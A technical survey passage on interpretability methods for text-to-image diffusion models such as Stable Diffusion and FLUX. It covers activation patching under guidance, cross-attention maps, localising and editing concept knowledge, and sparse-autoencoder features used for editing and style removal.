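The shortcuts mainly complicate layer-by-layer patching. Suppose a researcher generates a red car and a blue car from the same starting noise and, at one step, copies the output of the U-Net's middle layers from the red run into the blue one. If the car stays blue, the middle layers may still have represented the colour, because the shortcuts carry values from the blue run around them. The later cross-attention layers also receive information about the word "blue" directly from the prompt's text vectors. To replace everything computed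 up to that point, the researcher also has to copy the values on every shortcut and replace the text vectors for all the later layers.

The U-Net also lacks a single residual stream. Vectors have different widths at different stages, and the network usually concatenates a shortcut's values with the existing ones instead of adding them. The virtual-weights calculation, which multiplies an early layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix, requires both layers to use the same stream, so in a U-Net it works at best within a single stage.

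### Diffusion transformers and FLUX.1

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer. FLUX groups the latent into patches of 2 × 2 places and gives each patch its own position and residual stream, so a 512 × 512 image has 1,024 positions. These residual streams restore the running sum that most interpretability tools assume.

FLUX differs from a language model in rescaling its layers according to the noise level. For a residual stream y, an attention or feed-forward layer in the first part of the network computes

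y ← y + gate · Layer(scale · norm(y) + shift)

Here norm(y) is the stream rescaled to a standard size. A small network computes the gate, scale and shift from the noise level and CLIP's summary of the prompt. Each of the three is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each dimension of the stream. A Flamingo gate, by comparison, is a single number that stays fixed after training.

Because of the gates, a feature's strength alone doesn't determine how much it contributes. Suppose a feature adds 2.0 to one dimension of a layer's output at two different steps. If that dimension's gate is 0.1 at the first step and 0.6 at the second, the feature adds 0.2 to the stream at the first step and 1.2 at the second. For a single step and prompt, the gates are constant, so the stream is still a plain sum of what the layers add. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) relies on this to build attribution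 graphs for FLUX.

Black Forest Labs has published FLUX's code and some of its weights, but Greenberg had to work out the architecture from the code because he found no official technical description. The network has 12 billion parameters and two kinds of block:

| | Double-stream blocks | Single-stream blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Number and order | 19, at the start | 38, after them |
| Weights | Separate for text and image | The same for both |
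| Attention | Text and image positions together | Text and image positions together |
| Feed-forward layer | Works on the result of the attention layer | Works in parallel with attention, from the same input |

*SHIFT* (2026) describes text and image in the double-stream blocks as separate residual streams that interact through joint attention. Block layouts vary between models, and according to Mazur and colleagues, all 24 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are double-stream.

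Joint attention makes attention knockout harder to interpret than in Flamingo or a U-Net, where information flows in only one direction between text and image. In FLUX, text positions also attend to image positions, so by the tenth block the stream at the word "red" may contain information about the car in the picture. Blocking attention from the image positions to that word would then block this information as well as information about the word itself. At the next denoising step, the text stream restarts from the original T5 vectors, so information it gathered about the picture carries over only if it affected the latent.

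The prompt also reaches the image by two routes, through attention to the T5 vectors and through the gates that CLIP's summary sets in every block. If a researcher replaces the T5 vectors for "a cat" with those for "a dog", the gates are still set by a CLIP summary of "a cat". Blocking all attention from image positions to text positions doesn't remove CLIP's influence either. A complete swap has to replace the outputs of both encoders, and comparing it with separate swaps would show how much each contributes.

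### Guidance and its trap

A diffusion model that only follows the procedure above often produces pictures that match the prompt weakly. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual remedy. During training, the software randomly replaces some of the prompts with an empty one, so a single network learns to predict noise with and without a prompt. At each step of generation, the network runs twice. Let c be the prediction with the prompt and u the prediction without it. The sampler then uses

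guided prediction = u + w(c − u)

At w = 1, the result is the prompted prediction. Larger values exaggerate whatever the prompt changed. Ho and Salimans write the formula differently, so their w is one less than this one. In their tests on a model that generates pictures of named categories, raising w from 1 to 5 increased the Inception score, which mainly measures how confidently a classifier recognises the pictures, from 54 to 260. FID worsened from 1.8 to 26, partly because the pictures became less varied.

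Greenberg used w = 7.5 to generate images with Stable Diffusion 2.1. At that setting, the measured effect of an intervention depends heavily on which of the two passes it touches. Suppose that for one number in the latent u = 0.20 and c = 0.30, so the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. A researcher then suppresses a feature, which changes the network's prediction by d = 0.02:

| Passes in which the prediction changes by d | Change in the guided prediction | With d = 0.02 |
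|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 7.5d | 0.15 |
| Unprompted only | −6.5d | −0.13 |
| Both | d | 0.02 |

The same feature can therefore seem seven times as important in one study as in another, just because one group patched only the prompted pass and the other patched both. This mistake is easy to make because software often runs the two passes together as a batch, and an intervention may apply to half of the batch or all of it.

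Intervening in both passes also weights features unequally. A feature for cats may be active only when the prompt mentions a cat. Suppressing it then changes only the prompted prediction, and guidance multiplies the effect by 7.5. A feature for soft lighting might be equally active in both passes, so its effect wouldn't be multiplied. Ranking features by their effect on the guided prediction will therefore favour those that respond to the prompt. That ranking is accurate for the pictures the model produces at w = 7.5, but not for what the network computes in a single pass. Reporting the effects on c and u separately would avoid the confusion.

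FLUX.1 [dev], one of the versions with public weights, doesn't need the second pass. Black Forest Labs trained it to imitate the guided output of a commercial version of the same size, and it receives the guidance strength as an input. The multiplication no longer happens in a formula outside the network, so researchers can't undo it by separating c from u. The guidance strength also helps set the gates, so a feature's contribution may change with it, and results from one guidance strength may not hold at another.

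### The same weights at every step

The denoising network uses the same weights at every step, but its inputs go from almost pure noise to an almost finished picture. A probe that recognises a cat's position near the end may fail near the start, even if the network represents the position at both times, because the activations have different typical values. The same direction could also respond to an animal's outline in noisy inputs and to its fur in clean ones.

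A researcher can specify where a feature is active in a language model by giving a layer and a position. In a diffusion model, they also have to give the step and, if the model uses guidance, the pass. With 1,024 image positions, 512 text positions and 57 blocks, FLUX produces about 4.4 million residual-stream vectors for one picture in 50 steps, while a 32-layer language model produces 3,200 for a 100-token prompt.

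Recording the noise level is better than recording the step number. A sampler uses only some of the noise levels the model was trained on, so the model receives very different inputs at step 10 of 20 and step 10 of 50. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders can take the noise level as an extra input, as Mazur and colleagues' do.

Repeated use of the network complicates patching too. Changing an activation at step 5 alters the latent, and therefore the input to every later step. Those steps may strengthen the change or undo it. If the final picture looks normal, the activation may have been unimportant, or the remaining 45 steps may have undone the change. Measuring the effect on both the prediction at step 5 and the final picture would distinguish these cases.

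The same problem affects comparisons between prompts. Researchers can start two runs from identical noise, one with the prompt "a cat" and the other with "a dog". This controlled pair is easier to make than two matching photographs. But the latents diverge after the first step, and by step 20 the runs differ in much more than one word. To isolate the word's effect at step 20, a researcher can feed the cat run's latent to the network twice, once with each prompt. Copying values between ordinary runs is still useful for other purposes. *ReFlex* (2025) edits images with FLUX by injecting intermediate values from the run for one image into the run for another.

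Attribution graphs have a related limit. A language model's graph can trace an output back to the words of the prompt, but a graph of one diffusion step traces it back to the prompt and to patches of a noisy latent, which all the earlier steps produced. A graph of step 20 might show that a cat's ear depends on a patch of the latent, but not how the earlier steps began to form the ear there.

### No words to read, and no single answer to score

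The logit lens has no direct counterpart in an image diffusion model, because there is no vocabulary to project an activation onto, though diffusion models that generate text do have one. In a diffusion transformer, a researcher could apply the final layer to the residual stream partway through the network, but the result would be a patch of predicted noise or velocity, which doesn't correspond to a word. In a U-Net, even this is impossible at most stages, because the vectors have the wrong width for the final layer.

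The clean estimate comes closest to a replacement. It turns the output of any step into a picture, so a researcher can see when a cat first becomes recognisable. However, it shows progress only between steps, not between layers. Early estimates can also be blurry even if the network already represents the cat, because a blur is the best prediction while the cat's pose is undecided.

Because a diffusion model has no output vocabulary, patching also has no obvious score. In a language model, the logit difference measures exactly how far a patch moved the answer. In a diffusion model, a researcher can compute the distance between two predictions, but a large distance might mean a different animal or just a different pattern of grass. To tell whether a patch turned a cat into a dog, a person or another model has to classify the image.

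People can do this reliably if the question is narrow enough. In ten experiments on FLUX, Mazur and colleagues showed raters pairs of images made from the same seed, one with an intervention and one without. The raters answered a fixed question without knowing which image was which. Five of the experiments had three raters each, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.71 and 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other five had a single rater.

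The effect of an intervention can vary with the starting noise, so one picture is not enough to judge it. If suppressing a feature removes a hat from 6 of 10 pictures, the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 85%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Some pictures would lack a hat even without the intervention, so the researcher also needs the unaltered picture from each starting noise for comparison.

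A vision-language model can rate many more images than people can, and Mazur and colleagues used one as an additional rater in all ten experiments. Scoring images with CLIP takes even less compute, but CLIP does poorly at distinguishing some clearly different images. It is also a text encoder in Stable Diffusion and FLUX. If CLIP represents "a cube on a sphere" and "a sphere on a cube" almost identically, the generator may draw the wrong one and CLIP may score it as correct.

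## Where does a diffusion model keep what it knows about a concept?

If a prompt ends with "in the style of Van Gogh", Stable Diffusion usually produces something that looks like a Van Gogh, so some part of the model must connect the name with the look. Researchers have searched for such parts using attention weights, directions in the U-Net's activity, patching and direct changes to the weights. Their answers seem to conflict, partly because "where" can mean the place where a word influences the picture, the place where a researcher can most easily change a concept, or the weights that store how it looks, and these needn't be the same.

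### Drawing a word's attention as a map

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined the U-Net's cross-attention weights into one map per word. They enlarged the maps to the size of the picture and added them up across all heads, layers and denoising steps. To get an outline, they kept the pixels that reached at least 40% of the map's highest value.

They tested the maps on 200 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, half made from ordinary captions and half from captions with randomly swapped nouns. They outlined the objects by hand and measured overlap as the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the total area the two cover. The average overlap was 60.7% for ordinary captions and 58.3% for those with swapped nouns. Marking the whole picture would score 21.1% and 19.3%. CLIPSeg, a model trained on outlined objects, scored about 71% on both.

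The maps also give clues about errors. When the prompt names two similar things, such as a giraffe and a zebra, Stable Diffusion often draws only one of them, and the maps for the two words overlap more than usual. The map for an adjective spreads far beyond the object it describes. When Tang and colleagues held the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed, so the wide map matched the adjective's real effect on the image.

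Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, used cross-attention maps to edit pictures made by Google's Imagen. When they changed "lemon cake" to another kind of cake in the prompt, the composition changed completely, even with the same starting noise. To preserve it, they ran both prompts side by side from the same noise. At each step, they replaced the second run's attention maps with those from the first, but kept the second prompt's value vectors. This produced a different cake in the same arrangement.

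Swapping the maps at every step can constrain the new picture too much. When Hertz and colleagues replaced "bicycle" with "car" in one prompt, the model still drew a bicycle. Swapping the maps only in the early steps, which settle the composition, let it draw a car. The failed edit suggests that the roles of the map and the value overlap, since a detailed enough map also determines an object's shape. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) separates them more sharply, describing the map as linking words to regions and the value as identifying the content.

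### What the map leaves out

As in Flamingo, an attention map shows how a head distributed its attention, but not how much that affected the output. Suppose that at one position a head gives "car" a weight of 0.6 and "red" a weight of 0.2. If the value for "car" would move the prediction by 0.1 and the value for "red" by 2.0, then "car" contributes 0.06 and "red" contributes 0.4, even though the map shows "car" as the dominant word.

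A word's attention weight also depends on the other words in the prompt. *Attention Frequency Modulation* (2026) points out that each position's weights form a probability distribution over the prompt. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0 before the softmax. The first word gets 67% of the attention. If the second word's score rises to 2, the first word's share falls to 47%, even though its own score hasn't changed.

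It isn't even certain which word's meaning a map represents. In CLIP's text encoder, each word can attend to the words before it, so the vector at "car" in "a red car" may already contain the colour. The map for "car" would then also show where some of the information about colour went.

Prompt-to-prompt answers part of this objection because it intervenes on the maps, and the picture's layout follows them. It doesn't show that one word's map accurately represents that word's influence. A researcher could test that by keeping the map, replacing the word's value vector with an average, and checking whether the parts of the picture that change match the map. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026), which builds a tool for exploring these maps, treats them as useful evidence about attribution but not as true object masks.

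### Concepts that watch the picture

Diffusion transformers such as FLUX have no separate cross-attention layers, and their text vectors change from block to block. To get a map for "sky" when the prompt doesn't mention it, a researcher would have to add the word to the prompt, which might change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding words that receive information from the image but can't influence it.

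ConceptAttention encodes each concept, such as "dragon" or "sky", with the T5 text encoder and passes it through FLUX's double-stream blocks using the text weights. The concept vectors attend to the image and to one another, but the image and the prompt don't attend to them. In each block, the method takes the dot product of each image patch's attention output with each concept's attention output. A softmax over the concepts converts each patch's dot products into shares, and averaging these shares over the later blocks gives a map of where each concept appears in the image.

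These are the overlap scores on photographs that people had outlined:

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention on FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Attention weights in FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| Tang and colleagues' maps, with SD-XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |

SD-XL is a larger successor to the early versions of Stable Diffusion. Comparing the value vectors directly scored only 29.7 on ImageNet-Segmentation. Attention outputs combine the attention weights with the values, so their advantage supports the objection that the weights alone omit something important.

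Helbling and colleagues added noise to the photographs before giving them to FLUX. The maps were best at a middle noise level rather than on nearly clean images, and later blocks gave better maps than earlier ones. Most ImageNet-Segmentation pictures show one central object, so the result also shows that FLUX's activations separate foreground from background in an easily readable form.

ConceptAttention can't show what FLUX used to make a picture, because its concept vectors have no effect on the picture. It works more like a probe that uses the text weights instead of a trained classifier. A trained linear probe could look for properties that are harder to name in a word. For example, a probe trained on photographs with measured depths could look for each patch's distance from the camera. To find out whether the model uses that information, a researcher would have to push the activations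 along the probe's direction and check whether objects move nearer or farther away.

### Directions in the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for such directions in the bottleneck, the U-Net's smallest grid. They call the activations there h-space. Adding a direction to these activations can, for example, give a face a smile.

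It matters where in the sampler's calculation the change enters. With no fresh noise, the sampler computes the next latent as

next x = √A_next · clean estimate + √(1 − A_next) · predicted noise

The network's predicted noise appears in both terms, because the clean estimate is computed by subtracting it. Suppose A rises from 0.25 to 0.29 in one step and the researcher's change adds 0.1 to the predicted noise. The first term falls by 0.093 and the second rises by 0.084, so they nearly cancel and the latent moves by only 0.009. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the changed activations for the clean estimate and the original ones for the second term, which makes the effect about ten times as large in this example.

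In the procedure from *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), the researcher makes these changes only in the early, noisy steps. The sampler then continues normally and adds fresh noise in the last steps. To edit a real photograph, the researcher first runs the sampler backwards to find starting noise that reproduces it.

Kwon and colleagues report that the directions are homogeneous (the same change has much the same effect on different images), linear, and consistent across denoising steps. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found something similar for style in a latent diffusion model, where bottleneck activations for different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels it examined.

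Kwon and colleagues used separate datasets of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and portraits. A single smile direction is easier to find in a model that only generates faces than in one that also generates churches. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that the bottleneck determines most of an image's high-level content but doesn't fully specify the image, as expected in a network whose skip connections carry information around the bottleneck. Finding a direction that adds a smile shows that the bottleneck is a good place to control smiles, but the weights that draw the mouth could still be in later layers.

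### Restoring one layer at a time

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where Stable Diffusion stores knowledge about a concept. Their prompts included 560 of the form "A [object] in the style of [artist]", 560 about colours, 168 about objects in places, and others about actions. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embedding of the important words, such as "Van Gogh", which made the style disappear. They then restored one layer at a time to its activations from the clean run, doing so at every denoising step for layers in the U-Net.

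CLIP was used to score how well each restored picture matched the original caption. Human ratings on ten prompts per attribute helped set the score at which a layer counted as causal.

Many layers of the U-Net could restore a concept, and which layers could do so varied by concept. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. Most of the important layers were self-attention or convolutional layers, and more of them were in the upsampling half of the network. Cross-attention layers mattered surprisingly little, although the one in the middle of the U-Net could restore actions.

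The result was much simpler in the text encoder, where only the first self-attention layer could restore the concept, and only at the last word of the important phrase ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). Basu and colleagues expected neither result, because earlier work had traced facts in language models to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

The finding that knowledge is spread through the U-Net may partly result from copying activations at every denoising step. By the later steps of the clean run, the latent already looks like a Van Gogh, so a layer's activations contain information about the picture itself. Copying them into the corrupted run could therefore restore the style even if the layer stores no knowledge about Van Gogh. Copying from only the first few steps, before the style is visible, would help to distinguish stored knowledge from information about the picture.

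The first layer of the text encoder also has an advantage because every later layer can use its output. A clean output from the eighth layer is added to a running sum that still contains the corrupted outputs of the first seven. This advantage may exaggerate the first layer's importance, but it doesn't explain why such an early layer is enough.

The result also depends on the text encoder. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found a single causal location in Stable Diffusion 2.1 as well, but not in SD-XL, which has two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. Only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL's U-Net could restore a concept, and no layer in DeepFloyd's did so strongly.

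### Giving some layers a different prompt

The 2024 work therefore introduced another test, called LocoGen. Normally every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors. The researchers gave a few neighbouring layers the vectors for "a house in the style of a painting", while the rest received those for "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the Van Gogh style vanished, those few layers controlled it. They tried every group of neighbouring layers to find the smallest one that made the style vanish.

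Groups of two to five layers were enough. These are the layers where the groups begin:

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

"Facts" are pairings such as a country and its president. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, so its groups are a small part of the network. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures and confirmed the expected change in 92.6% of them.

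OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on images from Midjourney, stores knowledge about concepts in the same locations as version 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the locations depend more on the architecture than on the training data, but OpenJourney may have kept the arrangement of the weights it started from. Training the same architecture twice from random weights would be a better test.

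DeepFloyd kept different facts in different layers. Its knowledge of the British monarch depended on a group of layers starting at layer 6, while its knowledge of the president of the United States depended on a group starting at layer 12. A table that lists a single starting layer for "facts" would therefore be misleading for this model, and perhaps for others if researchers tested enough individual facts.

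The two studies' results can both be true, because a cross-attention layer can be necessary for a concept without being sufficient to produce it. The 2023 study found that cross-attention layers hardly mattered, but it tested whether restoring a layer could bring a concept back while the other cross-attention layers still received corrupted text. In 2024, LocoGen found that two cross-attention layers controlled style by changing the prompt they received and checking whether the style survived without their contribution. LocoGen varied only the text that cross-attention layers receive, so it couldn't have found knowledge in self-attention or convolutional layers.

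Both results are consistent with style information entering the U-Net mainly at a few cross-attention layers, then spreading to other layers and, through the latent, to later denoising steps. One way to test this would be to give the Van Gogh prompt only to layers 8 and 9 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the plain prompt to the others. If layers 8 and 9 are sufficient as well as necessary, the style should still appear.

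### Does a successful edit show where a concept is?

Both studies supported their locations by editing the weights there. In 2023, Basu and colleagues changed the output matrix W of the text encoder's first self-attention layer. Let k be the vector that reaches W for "Van Gogh", and v the vector that the original matrix W′ produces for the replacement, such as "a painting". The new matrix minimises

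sum of ‖W k − v‖² + λ ‖W − W′‖²

The first term asks for the replacement's output, and the second keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The best W has an exact formula, so no training is necessary:

W = (λ W′ + sum of v kᵀ) (λ I + sum of k kᵀ)⁻¹

With single numbers instead of matrices, suppose W′ = 1, k = 2 and the target v is 0.5. The old output is W′k = 2. If λ = 1, the new W is (1 + 1) / (1 + 4) = 0.4 and the output is 0.8. If λ = 0.1, the new W is 0.27 and the output is 0.54, which is closer to the target but requires a larger change to the weight.

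The edit takes less than a second. After the researchers changed who the model depicts as president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the CLIP score for Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. They also removed 50 artistic styles from one model.

Other methods change the text projections, the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values for cross-attention. Gandikota and colleagues did this with an exact formula in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, and in 2024 Basu and colleagues applied a similar formula to the layers identified with LocoGen. Their edit worked in all the models in the table above, although it removed style less completely from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL.

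The best argument that these edits show where a concept is stored is a 2023 control experiment, in which the same edit had no useful effect in any of the text encoder's other eleven layers. In 2024, editing only the chosen cross-attention layers also worked better than editing all of them. So tracing does help researchers choose where to edit.

Changing a model's output by editing its text encoder doesn't show that the concept is stored there, because the edit leaves the U-Net's weights unchanged. Anyone who saves the original encoder's vectors for "Van Gogh" and gives them to the U-Net will get the original picture. The edit cuts the link between the name and the style, but the model can still generate images in that style.

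It is also hard to infer where a concept is stored from successful edits, because they work in many parts of the model. Researchers have removed or replaced concepts by changing the text encoder, by changing a few or all of the cross-attention layers, and by retraining the U-Net. If every successful edit showed where a concept is stored, the same concept would be stored in all of these places. A simpler explanation is that all of these parts help turn the prompt into an image, so changing any of them can change the image.

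A failed edit is also weak evidence about where a model stores a concept. In DeepFloyd, LocoGen found layers that controlled a concept, but editing those layers didn't work. Basu and colleagues explain that the edit redirects only the vector at the last word of the important phrase. In T5, DeepFloyd's text encoder, words attend in both directions, so later words also carry information about the concept. The edit may have targeted the right layers but missed some of the words that carry the concept.

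A stricter test would check whether the model can still produce the concept without being given its name. After an edit that removes Van Gogh's style, a researcher could prompt the model with a description of thick, swirling strokes, or add noise to one of his paintings and have the model denoise it with an empty prompt. If the style returns, the edit only stopped his name from producing it. If no method brings the style back, while other styles still work, the edited weights were probably part of what produced it.

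### Parts smaller than a layer

Some methods locate a concept more precisely than by layer. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues compared entries of the key and value vectors for prompts with and without an artist's style. Switching off the 50 or 100 entries that differed most, out of 1,280, largely removed the style. Switching off more removed it more thoroughly but made the pictures worse, so these entries probably also serve other purposes.

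*Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) scores each attention head by how strongly it responds to each of many visual concepts. While the model generates random images, each head receives one word per concept, and averaging its attention to that word over the image gives the score. Researchers can then draw a map from only the most responsive heads, whereas Tang and colleagues combined all the heads.

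*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) searched over 10 million attention maps to find how a prompt determines the relative positions of two objects. The search averaged the attention between types of words and types of image patches, such as the word for a relation and the patches showing one of the objects. It led to a circuit built around two cross-attention heads. The models studied receive text only through cross-attention, so FLUX, which uses joint attention, may work differently.

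Mazur and colleagues describe two further approaches. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) score each component of the model for a concept, so their method can cover more than cross-attention. Bae and colleagues (2026) look for spectral directions within cross-attention, which could isolate a concept more precisely than choosing a whole head. Mazur and colleagues point out that such methods explain a concept through one kind of component or through separate scores. If a head and a later convolutional layer both score highly for "Van Gogh", the scores don't show whether the layer uses the head's output or produces the style independently.

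## Can a diffusion model's activity be split into readable features?

Kwon and colleagues looked specifically for a direction for smiles and found one. A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands of directions from a network's activations without being told what to look for, and researchers then work out what each direction represents. Both stages are more complicated in image generators, because activations vary with the block, position, denoising step and guidance pass, and have no words attached.

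### What goes into the dictionary

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL trained to make a picture in one to four steps. Its U-Net has no single residual stream, so they had to choose where to train their autoencoders. They switched off each of the 11 cross-attention blocks in turn and chose the four that affected the picture most. For each of these, they trained an autoencoder on the block's output minus its input, so that the features represent what the block adds.

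The autoencoder treats every position in the image as a separate training example. On a 16 × 16 grid, one picture supplies 256 vectors, with no information about where each came from. A feature for cats can therefore be active wherever the cat is, and its strengths at each position form a map over the picture. But the autoencoder can't use the fact that neighbouring positions usually show the same thing.

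SDXL Turbo can generate an image in a single step, so researchers don't have to choose which steps to use. For models that take many steps, they can train one autoencoder on all the steps, as Cywiński and Deja did in *SAeUron* (2025), or a separate one for each step, as Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi did in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025). They can also give the autoencoder the step as an extra input.

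Researchers have to label a feature using only pictures with its active regions marked. Surkov and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe what such pictures had in common. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, had Google's Gemini write a description, then checked whether Gemini could use it to recognise other pictures that activate the feature. Tinaz and colleagues preferred object detectors, because language models miscount objects and sometimes report ones that aren't there. They label a feature "dog" if its active region overlaps the outline of a dog by more than 50%. This works only for things with outlines, so they chose their style features partly by eye.

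| Study | Model | Activations | Steps | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo | Updates from four U-Net blocks | One-step generation | 5,120 |
| Cywiński and Deja | Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained further | Outputs of two U-Net blocks | All 50 together | 20,480 |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Updates from three U-Net blocks | First, middle and last, separately | 5,120 |
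| Shabalin and colleagues | FLUX.1 [schnell] | Residual stream | One-step generation | 64,000 in the labelling test |

### Four blocks with different roles

Surkov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on activity from 1.5 million prompts, which gave 384 million vectors for each block. The figures below for variance explained and change in the picture come from autoencoders that allowed ten active features at each position. For the tests of editing and longer runs, the team used its best autoencoders, which allowed 160.

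| Block of SDXL Turbo | Apparent role | Variance explained | Change in the picture | Similarity, features | Similarity, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last on the way down | Composition | 73.7% | 0.258 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Bottleneck | Unclear | 58.8% | 0.163 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| First on the way up | Local detail | 64.2% | 0.162 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Second on the way up | Colour, texture and style | 67.1% | 0.145 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

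The similarity columns give the average CLIP similarity between pictures that strongly activate the same feature or the same neuron. Random pictures score 0.57. By this measure, features are more specific than neurons in every block, though only slightly at the bottleneck.

The "change in the picture" column shows how much the picture changed, measured by LPIPS, when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the block's real update. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, and it is 0 for identical images. The autoencoder explained the most variance in the composition block's update, yet replacing that update changed the pictures most. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to how much of the picture an autoencoder misses.

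To test whether features control the picture, Surkov and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig" in place of "bunny". They generated both pictures from the same noise, found the features that differed most between the two animals, and transferred them from the pig's run to the bunny's. A good transfer makes the bunny picture match the pig prompt better without changing much else. They tested 296 pairs covering nine kinds of edit.

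Features beat neurons in eight of the nine kinds of edit. In the ninth, which was deleting an object, the object often reappeared elsewhere. Features also beat a simpler method that swaps the blocks' whole updates within the animal's outline, although Surkov and colleagues call that method "highly effective". As the researchers transferred more features, the results approached those of the simpler method. The dictionary's advantage seems to be that a researcher can choose to transfer only part of the difference.

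The most useful features for changing colour, material, background or style came mostly from the style block, and those for the other edits came from the detail block. Few came from the composition block, even though switching it off rearranges the whole picture. This may be because the paired prompts need little change of composition, as with a bunny and a pig in the same pose.

### Putting tiger stripes on a cat

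One feature in the style block, number 4977, is active on tiger fur. To test it on a picture of a cat, a researcher first generates the picture from a fixed prompt and seed. Suppose the cat's face covers 40 of the 256 positions. The researcher then repeats the run with the same prompt and noise, but at those 40 positions changes the block's update:

new update = update + a · f

Here f is the feature's direction, which has length 1, and a is the chosen strength. To scale a feature that is already active, the researcher adds a multiple of its current strength s instead:

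new update = update + b · s · f

If s is 3 at some position, b = 1 doubles it to 6 and b = −1 reduces it to 0. Scaling has no effect where s is already 0, so it can remove a tiger's stripes but can't add stripes to a cat. In both versions, whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in the update.

Because the two pictures share a prompt and seed, the added direction causes any difference between them. To show that the effect is specific to this feature, the researcher should repeat the run with a random direction of the same length, and use several seeds. It also helps to measure the change inside and outside the chosen area. When Surkov and colleagues strongly suppressed style-block features, colours changed by an average of 125 (on a scale up to 765) where the feature had been active and 27 where it hadn't. For the composition block, the figures were 148 and 116, so its features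 affect the whole picture. (The caption of their table gives the columns in the opposite order, but their discussion supports this reading.)

The same edit can fail with guidance. When Surkov and colleagues added the tiger feature in both the prompted and unprompted passes of ordinary SD-XL, no stripes appeared, even at double strength. Adding it in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the unprompted pass worked best. This is because, under the guidance formula, a change d made in both passes moves the guided prediction by only d, while opposite changes move it by 7.5d + 6.5d = 14d at w = 7.5.

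### Removing a style with one feature

Cywiński and Deja used features to stop a model from producing a chosen style or object. The model came from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for such methods, and was a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 objects. They trained one autoencoder on the block that most affects style and another on the block that most affects objects.

To find the features for a concept, they score each one at every step:

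score = share of all feature activity on pictures with the concept − share on other pictures

A feature that supplies 4% of the activity on Van Gogh pictures and 0.1% on the rest scores 3.9 percentage points. For each style, the chosen threshold selects one feature at each step, though the feature can differ between steps. For objects, it selects an average of 1.9 features. During generation, the method multiplies the selected features by a negative number wherever they are unusually active.

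A classifier then checks whether the concept has gone and whether everything else survives. The table compares the method with SalUn, which retrains the weights most relevant to the concept, and with Unified Concept Editing, which changes the text projections by a formula:

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
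| Cywiński and Deja | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |

Of the ten methods tested, this one has the best average for removing styles and the second best, after SalUn, for removing objects. However, the conditions favoured it, because the diffusion model had been trained on exactly these 50 styles and the autoencoder's training prompts named all of them. When Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on only 25 of the styles, it removed those styles 99.8% of the time, but the other 25 only 51% of the time.

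Cywiński and Deja also attacked the method with prompt prefixes optimised to bring the concept back. Style removal held up well, but the score for object removal fell sharply. They argue that the removed object usually stays absent, and that the classifier must output an object label even when nothing has replaced it. In support of this, the CLIP similarity between the images and the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240 after successful attacks.

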